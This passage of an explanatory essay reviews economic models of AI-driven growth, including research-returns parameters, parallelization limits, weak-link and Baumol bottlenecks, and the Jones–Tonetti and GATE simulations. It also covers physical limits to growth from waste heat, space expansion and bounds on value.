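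The six-year simulation depends most on the numbers for software. Trammell and Korinek cite a review by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, which found that the computing needed for a given AI ability has roughly halved each year. The number of AI researchers has grown a little more slowly than software efficiency, which puts β_S just below 1. But researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and higher spending together raise computing power about 3.75-fold a year, while better algorithms bring a threefold gain. If computing power were the only research input, those figures would put β_S at 1.2. With Eth and Davidson's slower rate of software progress, it would be 1.9.

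The true value of β_S presumably lies between the estimate that counts only people and the one that counts only computers. In the six-year case, the sum stays above 1 as long as β_S is below about 1.5, which is somewhere in the middle of that range. The simulated explosion therefore still occurs if β_S is moderately wrong, but not at every value the evidence allows.

A single β_S may also be too simple. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates gains in efficiency, which let more automated researchers run on the same chips, from gains in capability, which let them take over tasks that still need people. For growth to accelerate in the paper's model, each kind of progress has to return more than the research effort put into it, and rapid progress of one kind can't make up for a lack of the other. If efficiency doesn't improve, the number of automated researchers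 stays fixed and can't keep up as ideas get harder to find. More efficient AI without new capabilities allows for more researchers, but they are held up by the tasks that only people can do.

All these calculations also treat β as a constant. Ord notes that in the standard models, diminishing returns look the same at every level of technology, so they can never stop progress by themselves. But β might stay near 1 for several more doublings of software quality and then rise steeply as the best remaining improvements run out, and historical data on software can't rule that out.

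Even a good estimate of β leaves the timing uncertain. Trammell and Korinek point out that Bloom's method measures the combined effect of fishing out and stepping on toes, but doesn't show whether both are large or both are small. In the simplest software model, the combined effect determines whether growth explodes, but stepping on toes separately affects how fast. Suppose β_S is 0.8 and software quality doubles in the first year. If twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, the explosion takes nearly eight years. If they make progress only about 26% faster, with the same β_S, the explosion takes about 22 years.

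*When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), finds no consensus on whether automated AI research would make progress accelerate or level off. According to the report, better data may not settle the question, because the two sides make different assumptions about how AI research works and could interpret the same data differently. METR's finding of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic doesn't determine β_S either, because it is consistent with values above and below 1.

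### Learning from the real economy

A shortage of useful data could slow the software loop even if β_S is low. Trammell and Korinek suggest that recent AI progress has depended heavily on the huge amount of text on the internet, and that further progress may require information about how people do their jobs. Even a million brilliant AI researchers couldn't learn what goes wrong in a warehouse if nobody had recorded it. In that case, research would depend on the size and variety of the real economy, and computing power alone couldn't speed it up indefinitely.

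*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models AI's dependence on real-world data. Doing a task produces data about it. The data make AI better at that task and sometimes at similar ones, so AI takes over more of the work and produces more data. If capital stays fixed, automation is slow in the long run, and people keep doing a shrinking set of tasks for a very long time. If the economy can keep adding capital, output reaches infinity at a finite date, even when tasks depend strongly on one another and extra data bring steeply diminishing returns. In this model, the need for real-world data changes how growth becomes explosive, and perhaps how quickly, but doesn't prevent it.

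### Dividing research among many workers

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects to an assumption behind nearly all of these models. They allow for researchers duplicating each other's work, but assume that with enough researchers, technology can improve at any speed.

Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in the next ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, try them out, and use the results to decide what to try next. Extra factories can all make the same robot, but extra research teams are useful only if they find out different things, because a second copy of a blueprint adds nothing to the first. Non-rivalry, which lets the loop accelerate, also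 makes it harder to speed up research by adding researchers.

AI research has two bottlenecks of this sort. Training an AI model involves long chains of calculations that have to happen in order, so more computers allow more experiments but don't make any single experiment finish sooner. Researchers also have to divide the work, avoid repeating each other and combine what they learn. A company can't avoid these bottlenecks by trying every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models, too many to store, let alone test.

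Trammell uses "parallelization technology" to mean anything that lets more researchers work usefully at the same time, such as accurate simulators or software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Effective research is then limited by the number of researchers or by this technology, whichever is scarcer. As AI improves, both can increase, and the outcome depends on which increases faster.

A small extension of the software example shows his three cases. Suppose β_S is 0.8 and software quality doubles in the first year. The number of AI researchers grows in proportion to software quality, but the number who can usefully work at once grows as software quality raised to the power θ.

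- If θ is 1 or more, the limit never matters, and software quality reaches infinity after nearly eight years, as in the usual models.
- If θ is 0.9, growth still explodes, but it takes about 15 years.
- If θ is 0.8, software quality keeps doubling every year and never explodes.

If θ were even lower, growth would slow down. In this example, a modest difference in how well AI researchers work together determines whether software quality explodes within eight years or never does.

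Trammell doesn't think these limits have held research back much so far, because a shortage of researchers has usually been the bigger constraint. He also expects AI researchers to be much easier to organise than human ones. New copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and records without years of training. That could greatly increase how many can work together, but a one-time increase only postpones the problem if the number of researchers keeps growing explosively.

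AI could speed up research in other ways. Each system might become much better at choosing which experiments to run, and AI systems that do research presumably won't leave to start rival companies. Their lack of variety is a weakness at the moment, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed with him about it. This counts against the idea that running copies of the best AI researcher will raise the returns to research. But companies can alter AI systems far more easily than people can alter brains, so future AI teams could become more varied than human ones.

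Limits on parallel work, such as Ord's minimum time for each improvement, could end the acceleration and leave growth steady at a much higher rate. Reaching that rate could be enough to transform the world economy, so growth optimists don't need the acceleration to continue indefinitely.

Trammell proposes an experiment to test how much the limits matter. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how far each group gets in a fixed time. Beyond some group size, extra agents would mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly that size changes. Economists have hardly studied the question. Without an answer, a β_S below 1 is not enough to predict an explosion driven by software alone, though a β_S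 above 1 still counts against one.

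## Why bottlenecks could keep growth slow

A growth explosion could be held back by the difficulty of dividing research among many AI systems and, more broadly, by all the work that AI doesn't do. A firm that gets its software and legal advice for free still has to make things, deliver them and deal with customers. If those jobs take as long as before, the firm can't produce much more. Many economists therefore expect growth to stay near its usual rate for decades, even if AI becomes extraordinarily good at what it does.

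### Weak links

A weak link is an essential production task that improves slowly. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after cold weather made a rubber seal, called an O-ring, brittle, and better engines wouldn't have saved it. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the economist Michael Kremer partly had that accident in mind when he developed his "O-ring theory". Charles Jones's *The Weak Link Theory of Economic Development* (2007) used weak links to help explain why the richest countries have more than 50 times the income per person of the poorest. Jones has since applied the idea to AI.

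Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, describe an economy whose output depends on many tasks. Leaving out the weights for each task's importance, output is

Y = [Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …]^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task that get done. The number σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is 0, nothing makes up for a shortage, just as a second engine doesn't help a car with three wheels. When σ is 1 or more, an unlimited amount of any one task is enough to make output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3.

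The formula is easiest to follow when σ is 1/2, because it then becomes

1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …

If each Y is the speed over one of several equal stages of a journey, the times for the stages add up in the same way. Finishing a stage instantly saves only the time it used to take.

Now suppose that tasks making up a share s of an economy's costs become free and unlimited, while everything else stays the same. Output is then multiplied by

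(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software is about 2% of American GDP. With σ at 1/2, unlimited free software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a one-time gain of about 2%. If that gain were spread over ten years, it would add about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth during that decade only. With Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, the total gain would be under 1%.

The table gives output as a multiple of its starting level for some larger shares.

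| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One-third | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Jones and Tonetti assign a share of one-third to all work that could be done remotely on a computer. If σ is 0.3, even an unlimited amount of this work raises output by less than a fifth. In Jones's summer 2026 essay, according to Conversable Economist, cognitive work makes up half of all inputs and the gain is 19%. The formula gives that result when σ is 0.2.

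The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) makes a simpler version of the argument. It puts manufacturing, law and banking at roughly 20% of the American and British economies, so doubling productivity there would raise total output by only 20%. Even that figure is generous, because it assumes that people want twice as many contracts and loans at today's prices. The weak-link formula with σ at 1/2 gives 11%.

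But these calculations assume that the people whose work AI takes over do no other work. If the displaced office workers instead moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the number of people in those jobs would double in the one-third example. The gain in output would then rise from 19% to about 48%, even with σ at 0.3 and no extra equipment. Few accountants can quickly become electricians, so the actual gain should be lower at first and rise with time.

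The main evidence for a low σ comes from studies of how easily firms replace workers with equipment. One review that Jones and Tonetti cite argues for an average of 0.3, and two more recent papers find values between 0.4 and 0.7. Those estimates should overstate σ, because firms can respond to higher wages by automating more tasks as well as by changing the mix of tasks. All these studies describe an economy in which machines couldn't do most of what people do.

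### Baumol's cost disease

When some tasks improve much faster than others, the slow ones take up a growing share of spending and slow total growth. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol. Education and nursing have become more expensive relative to televisions largely because teaching and care still take about as much labor as they used to, while factories now produce far more televisions per worker.

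A two-task economy shows how this follows from weak links. Suppose σ is 1/2 and half the workers start in each task. Productivity rises by 10% a year in the first task and stays constant in the second. Output initially grows by about 5% a year. As the first task needs fewer people, workers move to the second. After 48 years the first task is a hundred times as productive, but it accounts for only 9% of costs, so its progress adds less than 1% a year to output. Total output is then 3.3 times its original level, and it can never exceed four times that level.

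Computers have followed this pattern. They kept getting more powerful, but their share of American business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% in recent data, because their prices fell faster than the quantity firms bought grew. *AI and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025) suggests that the same could happen with AI, with high incomes going to whatever remains scarce.

Research has weak links as well. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. *What if we could automate invention?* (New Things Under the Sun, 2022) explains an earlier model by Aghion, Jones and Jones, in which growth runs away only if machines take over invention completely. If people keep an important enough part of it, growth stays steady.

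In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) calculates how much an improvement in AI speeds up research in a laboratory with a fixed budget. The speedup is proportional to the machines' share of the budget, so if machines take 30% of spending, making them 1% better speeds up research by 0.3%. As machines improve, their share of spending falls, and each further improvement helps less. If σ is 1/2, and AI did half of all research tasks instantly and for free while the laboratory spent its whole budget on the other half, research would go four times as fast. Improving the AI further would have no effect until it could do some of the remaining tasks.

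### How much growth automation has already produced

Electricity, engines, antibiotics and computers all arrived during the last 150 years, while American income per person kept growing at about 2% a year. In Jones's pessimistic scenario, each may have done just enough to stop growth from slowing as ideas got harder to find, and AI may do the same. He also gives real weight to a scenario with much faster growth.

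Jones and Tonetti look for a firmer basis by measuring what automation did in the past. In their model, firms do each task with people or machines, whichever is cheaper. When a firm switches a task to a machine, the two cost the same, so the switch itself gains nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving at the task while people hardly do. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is then

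baseline growth + capital's share of income × the machines' lead,

where the lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs.

To estimate the baseline, Jones and Tonetti needed to know when each task was automated, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to search the literature. They asked it to list essential tasks that people could in principle do and that already existed at the start of the period, then estimate how far each had been automated at roughly ten-year intervals. For American private business, the average estimate rises from 33% automated in 1950 to 81% in 2023, which means that machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

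In the model, spreading the same workers over fewer tasks raises their productivity by about 2.4% a year. The corresponding measure of labour productivity grew by 2.3% a year, which leaves a baseline growth rate of about −0.1% for people's own productivity. Total factor productivity still grew by 1.2% a year. Since capital's share averaged 35%, machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

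In a thought experiment, machines keep improving as they did, but from 1950 no firm may use one for a task that people were still doing. The machines' tasks then become so cheap that capital's share of income falls almost to zero, and further improvements barely raise total output. By this calculation, at least 87% of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. Automation raised output mainly by spreading to new tasks, since weak links soon limited the gains from better machines for the old ones.

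That figure depends heavily on ChatGPT's dates. Jones and Tonetti themselves call the measurement "heroic". If tasks were automated at half the estimated rate, the machines' lead would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1 and the method would no longer give a useful lower limit. With the original dates but σ at 0.1, the loss would be at least 57%. The thought experiment also assumes that companies would have kept improving machines just as fast without any prospect of new uses for them, which seems unlikely.

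### Two simulated futures

The second half of the paper uses this history to make a forecast. Better ideas improve machines, machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. This loop is much like the ones growth optimists describe, but with a low σ it takes a long time to have much effect.

Jones and Tonetti simulate what happens to growth if machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. In one version of the simulation, every task is eventually automated. In another, 3% of tasks are reserved for people forever, and in the third, the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Growth is almost identical in all three for about 75 years. After that, full automation makes growth explode,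 while reserving 3% of tasks for people eventually brings it down to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve.

In the intermediate case, growth settles at about 19% a year, but only after a very long time. So even the cautious simulation supports a permanent return to ordinary growth only if some work is never automated.

The other simulation assumes that machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, where their lead is 9.5 points. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2%, about twice the usual US rate, so its dates are best read as years since the whole economy began to behave like the computer industry. The explosion comes about forty years after that point.

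Those results come from the March 2026 version, which carries a warning that the numbers may change, and some have. The February abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), put the machines' lead at 5 points or more, but in March the minimum across industries was 3. In Jones's slides for a talk in May, growth in the fast simulation reaches 13% by 2040, while the slow simulation hardly changed. The gap between the two futures is far larger than any of these revisions, and we can't tell from the history of automation which one AI will resemble.

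### Small estimates and slow adoption

Much of the present debate began with a ten-year forecast in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), in which Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and got 0.7 points. Over ten years, Acemoglu's estimate adds less than 1% to productivity, while Aghion and Bunel's adds about 7%.

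AI would add little to growth if it affected few tasks and saved only part of the cost of each. Cutting costs by 15% on tasks worth 5% of the economy saves 0.75% in total, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year over a decade. Cutting costs by 35% on tasks worth 20% of the economy saves 7%. People who disagree about such estimates disagree about how much work AI will change within ten years, and we can't learn much from either estimate about an AI that can do nearly everything.

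New technology also takes time to spread. Jones notes that electricity and computers took decades to change the economy, partly because companies had to redesign factories and reorganise work. Driverless cars finished a desert race organised by DARPA, the American military's research agency, in 2005, but more than twenty years later people still drive most cars. Realtid's *AI ökar tempot*, a Swedish news report, cites an estimate by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, but in just under 6% of working hours. If AI had doubled what people produced in those hours, total output would have risen by at most about 6%.

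Someone also has to check AI's work. Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026) contrasts AI with spreadsheets, which can contain bad data but don't invent arithmetic. The prominent law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion containing citations made up by an AI, and the opposing lawyers noticed them. If only an expert can tell whether AI's work is right, the expert's time becomes the bottleneck. This should matter less in programming and mathematics, where computers can do much of the checking, than in work where mistakes take months to show up.

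Regulation can create a weak link even where the technology works. A law that requires a licensed doctor to sign every prescription makes doctors' time essential however good the AI is. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that rules will hold back growth for long, citing England's failure to keep its industrial machinery from leaking abroad. But an export ban fails once a few people smuggle out the designs, while a rule about who may treat patients in Ohio still applies there after Texas repeals its own. Such rules could slow growth in many places for a long time, but they are much less likely to prevent explosive growth everywhere, because one large country with looser rules could be enough to raise world growth.

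### Aiming at the bottleneck

Growth optimists mostly accept the formula, but they object to treating the weak links as fixed, because a shortage gives people a strong reason to try to relieve it.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task together. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that if unlimited software is worth 2% of GDP and ending the shortage of electricians is worth far more, companies should move their research from software to robots that can wire houses. The economists' assumption of a low σ strengthens this incentive, because it makes the scarce task especially valuable.

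Farboodi and colleagues find something similar in their model, where AI learns a task from data produced by doing it. When tasks depend strongly on one another, investment goes to the tasks with the least data. AI then gets more practice where it is weakest, and eventually all the tasks are automated. That doesn't prove a shortage will end quickly. Hospitals have long wanted to cut the cost of nursing, but that incentive hasn't yet led anyone to build a robot that can do a nurse's job.

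Coey also proposes adding AI workers to the model as a third input alongside people and ordinary machines. In the equation for a single task, output would be

Y_i = machines' work + people's work + AI workers' work,

and companies could make more AI workers by investing in them. This looks like a way to escape the slow growth of human labour, but people and machines can already replace each other completely within each task in Jones and Tonetti's model. Adding another kind of machine changes the result only if it is good at the tasks that existing machines do badly. If AI workers can write code but can't calm a confused patient at night, more of them add to the supply of something already plentiful.

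Two of Coey's other criticisms are harder to answer. Jones and Tonetti assume that a computer never makes a person better at a task the person still does, although people use AI in this way. They also use data from before AI could do research to estimate how quickly research produces new ideas, and AI may change that rate. Coey grants that proposing such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

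Epoch AI's GATE model, which links AI development to the wider economy, needs little automation to produce explosive growth. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth in the model can pass 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and 30% a year once it can do between 50% and 70%. They had expected explosive growth, but not so soon. Sceptics often cite Baumol effects as a serious obstacle to such growth, but in GATE these effects were even weaker than Potlogea and Ho had expected.

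They then added three assumptions that slow growth in the model: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors don't know how much work AI will eventually be able to do, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. With all three, when AI can do 40% of tasks, growth is still 12% a year, about the peak rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies in the twentieth century. Growth becomes explosive near full automation.

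GATE produces growth surges partly because automation can happen quickly in the model. Its standard setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.6, double the value that Jones and Tonetti use. If 30% of tasks became free at that σ and people moved into the rest, output would rise about 2.5-fold. Spread over five years, that gain is 20% a year, but over fifty years it would add less than 2% a year.

GATE's standard run has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho considered extremely unlikely when they published it. The International Monetary Fund expects 3.4%. The run also implies that the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, fifty times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had committed to their Stargate project over several years. Investors could probably see obstacles that the model leaves out, though they may have been making a colossal mistake.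 GATE doesn't model the slow spread of technology or the difficulty of building robots, and Potlogea and Ho mention future regulation as another possible reason for low investment. They conclude that confidence is unjustified in either direction, and GATE supports that conclusion better than it supports any particular growth rate.

### What the disagreement depends on

The size of the gain depends heavily on the assumptions. Suppose AI does nine-tenths of all work for free. If σ is 0.3 and the displaced workers stay idle, output rises 2.7-fold. If those workers all move into the remaining tenth and do it equally well, output rises 27-fold. If they move and σ is 1/2, it rises 100-fold, the figure Erdil and Besiroglu use for their temporary surge. Spread over twenty years, these gains amount to annual growth of about 5%, 18% and 26%.

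Even the lowest of these is more than twice the usual American rate, so weak links alone can't keep growth ordinary if AI takes over nine-tenths of work within twenty years. The slow forecasts also depend on automation being slow. At the historical pace that Jones and Tonetti estimate, automating nine-tenths of the tasks that people still do would take about 135 years, or about 55 at the computer industry's pace.

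Whether that pace will hold depends on how general AI's abilities are. Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* compares AI companies to a country that trains its people mainly in mathematics and tries to live by selling mathematical advice. Such a country would stay poor, because the world buys little mathematical advice and skill in mathematics doesn't make other industries much more productive. If each kind of work needs its own long development effort, even great progress in mathematics and coding could leave most of the economy unchanged. If AI has instead learned how to learn, the past pace of automation is a poor guide to its future pace.

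Robotics is the clearest example of a possible bottleneck. Jones and Tonetti list work that they expect people to keep doing for at least several decades, including rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks are needed for growth, and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. On this view, σ matters much less once the weak links no longer involve human labour, although energy and other physical inputs would still limit growth. Bayesian Investor thinks robots already learn well enough and mainly need more data, more computing power and ordinary hardware engineering.

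That is a bold extrapolation from progress on computer tasks, but it usefully gives a date. If a robot could rewire an old house in the early 2030s for less than an electrician charges, that would be strong evidence against the slow simulation. Success only in demonstrations would be much weaker evidence, because a weak link disappears only when firms can afford to replace it.

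## Whether growth can continue forever

Robots that could rewire old houses would remove one weak link, but they would still need energy and materials. Andreessen, who calls technology the only perpetual source of growth, wants the upward spiral to continue "forever". Whether that is possible depends on what "forever" means. Known physics allows a few decades of very fast growth, makes thousands of years at today's rate hard to believe, and almost certainly rules out a constant growth rate that never ends.

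### Waste heat

The best-known calculation starts from world energy use, which has grown by 2–3% a year over the past century. In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), the physicist Tom Murphy assumes 2.3% because that means roughly tenfold growth per century. People now use about 18 terawatts (TW), or 18 trillion watts. At 2.3% a year, energy use would grow about 9,000-fold in 400 years, to about 160,000 TW, which is more than the roughly 120,000 TW of sunlight the Earth absorbs.

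Nearly all of that energy ends up as heat, whatever it does on the way. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) notes that engineers can reduce waste heat but never eliminate it, and that with current technology it is comparable to the energy put in. The Earth loses heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to get hotter to radiate more. In Murphy's simplified model, the surface temperature in kelvin is

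T = [(S + H)/(2.27 × 10⁻⁷)]^(1/4) + 33

where S is the sunlight absorbed, about 960 watts per square metre of the Earth's disc, and H is the heat from energy use over the same area. The small number comes from the law of thermal radiation, and the 33 is a fixed allowance for the greenhouse effect. H is now about 0.14, which gives a temperature of 15 °C. After 400 years of 2.3% growth the average is about 74 °C, and roughly 20 years later it reaches the boiling point of water.

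The Earth would become uninhabitable well before then. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) uses climate models in which absorbing 10% to 21% more sunlight sets off a runaway greenhouse effect. If waste heat acts like extra sunlight, 2.3% growth would reach that point in about 300 years. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (Hein and Rudelle, 2020) sets a limit of 7 °C of warming from greenhouse gases and waste heat combined. It finds that GDP growth of 2% a year would reach that limit within a few centuries at best, even with plentiful fusion power.

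The calculation assumes that energy use keeps growing at its historical rate, that people use the energy on Earth, and that it comes from a source such as fusion, which adds new heat. Solar panels mostly divert sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. But solar energy on Earth can't exceed the sunlight that arrives, and 2.3% growth would reach that limit in about 400 years too. Murphy expects energy use to peak much sooner, possibly within decades, and doesn't offer any of this as a forecast.

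It does rule out Andreessen's goal of a thousandfold increase in energy use, at least on this planet. He also wants poorer countries to catch up with rich ones first, but even without that, the increase would add as much heat as 15% more sunlight, which is enough to cause a runaway greenhouse effect in some of the climate models.

### Growth on a fixed energy supply

Economists usually reply that GDP measures value and needn't rise in step with energy use. Abbot and Malani estimate that between 1965 and 2020 the world's population grew by 1.54% a year and income per person by 1.73%, while energy use grew by 2.07%. GDP per unit of energy therefore rose by 1.2% a year. If that continued, GDP could grow by 1.2% a year with no increase in energy use.

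People can produce more value from the same materials by arranging them better. The economist Paul Romer compares new ideas to recipes, which improve a meal without adding ingredients. The number of possible recipes is enormous, since even 20 steps can be put in more than two quintillion different orders. Abbot and Malani give the example of a pill that prevents dementia, which would be immensely valuable but take hardly any extra energy to make. They accuse Murphy of a category error for applying physical limits to GDP, which isn't a physical quantity.

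Andreessen goes further and cites the inventor Buckminster Fuller's prediction that eventually "you can do everything with nothing". Economists call this trend dematerialisation. Abbot and Malani's own data only partly support it. The data cover 18 resources, including land, fresh water, copper and energy, mostly from about 1960 to the late 2010s. Output per unit of resource rose for all but aluminium and lithium. Total use still rose for all 18, though generally by much less than output.

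Murphy grants that efficiency can keep improving for a while, but electric motors are already 80–90% efficient and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum. Once efficiency stops improving, all further growth must come from activities that use almost no physical resources. If those activities start as half of an economy that grows tenfold per century, physical goods fall from 50% of spending to 5% after a century and 0.5% after two. Food and energy would be almost free, although nobody could produce more of them. Murphy finds this absurd because one rich person could buy the whole supply and raise the price.

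A falling share isn't absurd in itself. Food used to take most of people's income and now takes a small part of it in rich countries. But farmers achieved that by growing far more food, whereas Murphy's economy has a fixed supply of energy. His argument is the weak-link argument with energy as the weak link. Abbot and Malani estimate that energy accounts for about 2% of output. Suppose everything else became free and unlimited while the energy supply and the efficiency of its use stayed fixed. Under the weak-link formula, output could rise about fivefold if the elasticity of substitution is 0.3, and 50-fold if it is 0.5. Growing at 2% a year, output would reach the first limit in about 85 years and the second in about 200. If the elasticity is 1 or more, the formula gives no upper limit on output.

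Abbot and Malani's main model sets the elasticity at exactly 1, which assumes away Murphy's objection. Even so, whether and when the economy reaches the waste-heat limit depends on β, which measures how much harder research becomes as technology advances. The economy reaches the limit in less than 100 years if β is 2.5, in less than 200 if it is 1.1, in more than a thousand if it is 1, and never if it is 0.9. The widely used estimate for the American economy is 3.1, which is on the pessimistic side.

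The results vary so much because the model keeps output growing at its historical rate and calculates how much energy that takes. With energy at 2% of output, making up for a 1% shortfall in technology takes about 65% more energy. A real economy would surely grow more slowly rather than produce dangerous amounts of heat, so the short deadlines are better read as dates by which growth would have slowed. Abbot and Malani use "never" to mean only that waste heat doesn't limit growth for at least a thousand years.

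Naudé relies on Murphy's calculation when he writes that "infinite growth is a fairy tale". He also accuses growth economists of "energy blindness" for assuming that other inputs can replace energy whenever it runs short. The second criticism is fair to models like Abbot and Malani's, whose results depend mostly on that assumption. Naudé goes too far when he says waste heat would boil the surface even if all energy were renewable, since sunlight used on Earth adds little new heat. His main target is the work of Joel Mokyr, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who won the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for explaining sustained growth. Growth can be sustained for centuries and still end, so his criticism of infinite growth applies much more to Andreessen than to them.

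### Expansion into space

Moving industry off the Earth would solve the Earth's heat problem. It would also provide far more energy, since the Sun emits about two billion times as much as reaches the Earth. People could in principle collect it with a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. But if energy use grew 2.3% a year, it would equal the Sun's entire output in about 1,300 years. Murphy calculates that the Milky Way's 100 billion stars would provide enough for another 1,100 years of growth, but even light takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

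Geometry sets a more fundamental limit on growth. A civilisation that expands in every direction at speed v fills a sphere of radius vt after t years, with a volume of (4/3)πv³t³. If stars are spread evenly, its resources grow in proportion to t³. The annual growth rate is then 3/t, which is 3% after 100 years, 0.3% after 1,000 and 0.03% after 10,000. The speed v cancels out, so faster ships provide more resources at any given date but don't change the growth rate.

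Under cubic growth, each doubling takes longer than the last. When a sphere expands at a constant speed, doubling its volume means increasing its radius by 26%, which takes 260 years if the expansion has already lasted 1,000 years and 2,600 years if it has lasted 10,000. Exponential growth, however slow, eventually overtakes cubic growth.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate when the speed of light would start to limit growth. For resources to grow at rate g, the radius R of the region supplying them has to grow at g/3, so its frontier has to move at gR/3. That speed reaches the speed of light, c, when R = 3c/g, which is 150 light-years at 2% growth and only 10 light-years at 30%, a radius that contains just a few of the nearest stars.

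In *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) try to make their assumptions as generous as possible. They imagine turning the whole mass of the Milky Way into people at once, each producing a googol (1 followed by 100 zeros) dollars of value a year. Over 100,000 years, this would amount to an annual return of 0.3% on everything humanity could invest today.

### How much value an atom can hold

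Cubic growth is a limit on matter, so optimists can reply that the value of each kilogram might keep rising. In *This Can't Go On* (2021), Karnofsky calculates that an economy growing by 2% a year would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size after 8,200 years. The galaxy contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could leave it in that time without travelling faster than light. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

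The economist Robin Hanson had made a similar argument in 2009. He wrote that growth couldn't stay at familiar rates for another ten thousand years, because people would eventually run out of useful things to learn about arranging atoms, and the speed of light would limit how fast they could reach more atoms. His colleague Bryan Caplan answered in a post on Econlib that "economics is about value, not matter". He argued that people could live in virtual worlds, where growth of 1% or even 10% a year could continue forever. Readers pointed out that simulations run on physical computers, which limits how many worlds anyone can run and how detailed they can be. Hanson replied in *Limits to growth* (2009), quoted in *The future of growth*, that if output doubled every 15 years, the economy would grow by a factor of 10²⁰⁰ in ten thousand years. He doubted that even very enjoyable virtual worlds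 could raise living standards that much.

Karnofsky's follow-up, *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, accepts that value needn't grow in proportion to matter. He imagines that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. He then imagines a year made up entirely of such seconds, with one person living that year for every atom in the galaxy. An economy growing 2% a year would reach that total in roughly 9,000 years. His own figure is 9,150, about 116 years too high, because he overstates the number of seconds in a year tenfold. If growth continued for another 1,200 years, each of those lives would have to be 20 billion times better.

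The argument assumes that growth is "really real", meaning that each year brings 2% more of whatever makes today's output valuable. Statisticians measure long-run GDP growth differently, by comparing each year's goods with those of a year or so before and multiplying the changes together. Measured GDP could therefore rise by a factor of 10⁷⁰ without anyone judging the final goods to be 10⁷⁰ times as valuable as today's. But such a rise would be a poor reason for enthusiasm about endless growth. Karnofsky asks why anyone should expect 2% growth to last that long when the trend is only about two centuries old. He doesn't claim to have proved that it's impossible, but his question is hard to answer.

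It is easier to prove that growth can't continue forever. Sandberg and Manheim argue that a limited region of space can hold only a limited amount of information, so the matter in it can be arranged in only finitely many ways. If someone ranks these arrangements from worst to best, there must be a best one, and once the world reaches it, it can't improve further. *Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes* (2024) raises the possibility that every directly measurable quantity has a similar limit. An economy could approach its limit in smaller and smaller steps, but it couldn't keep doubling.

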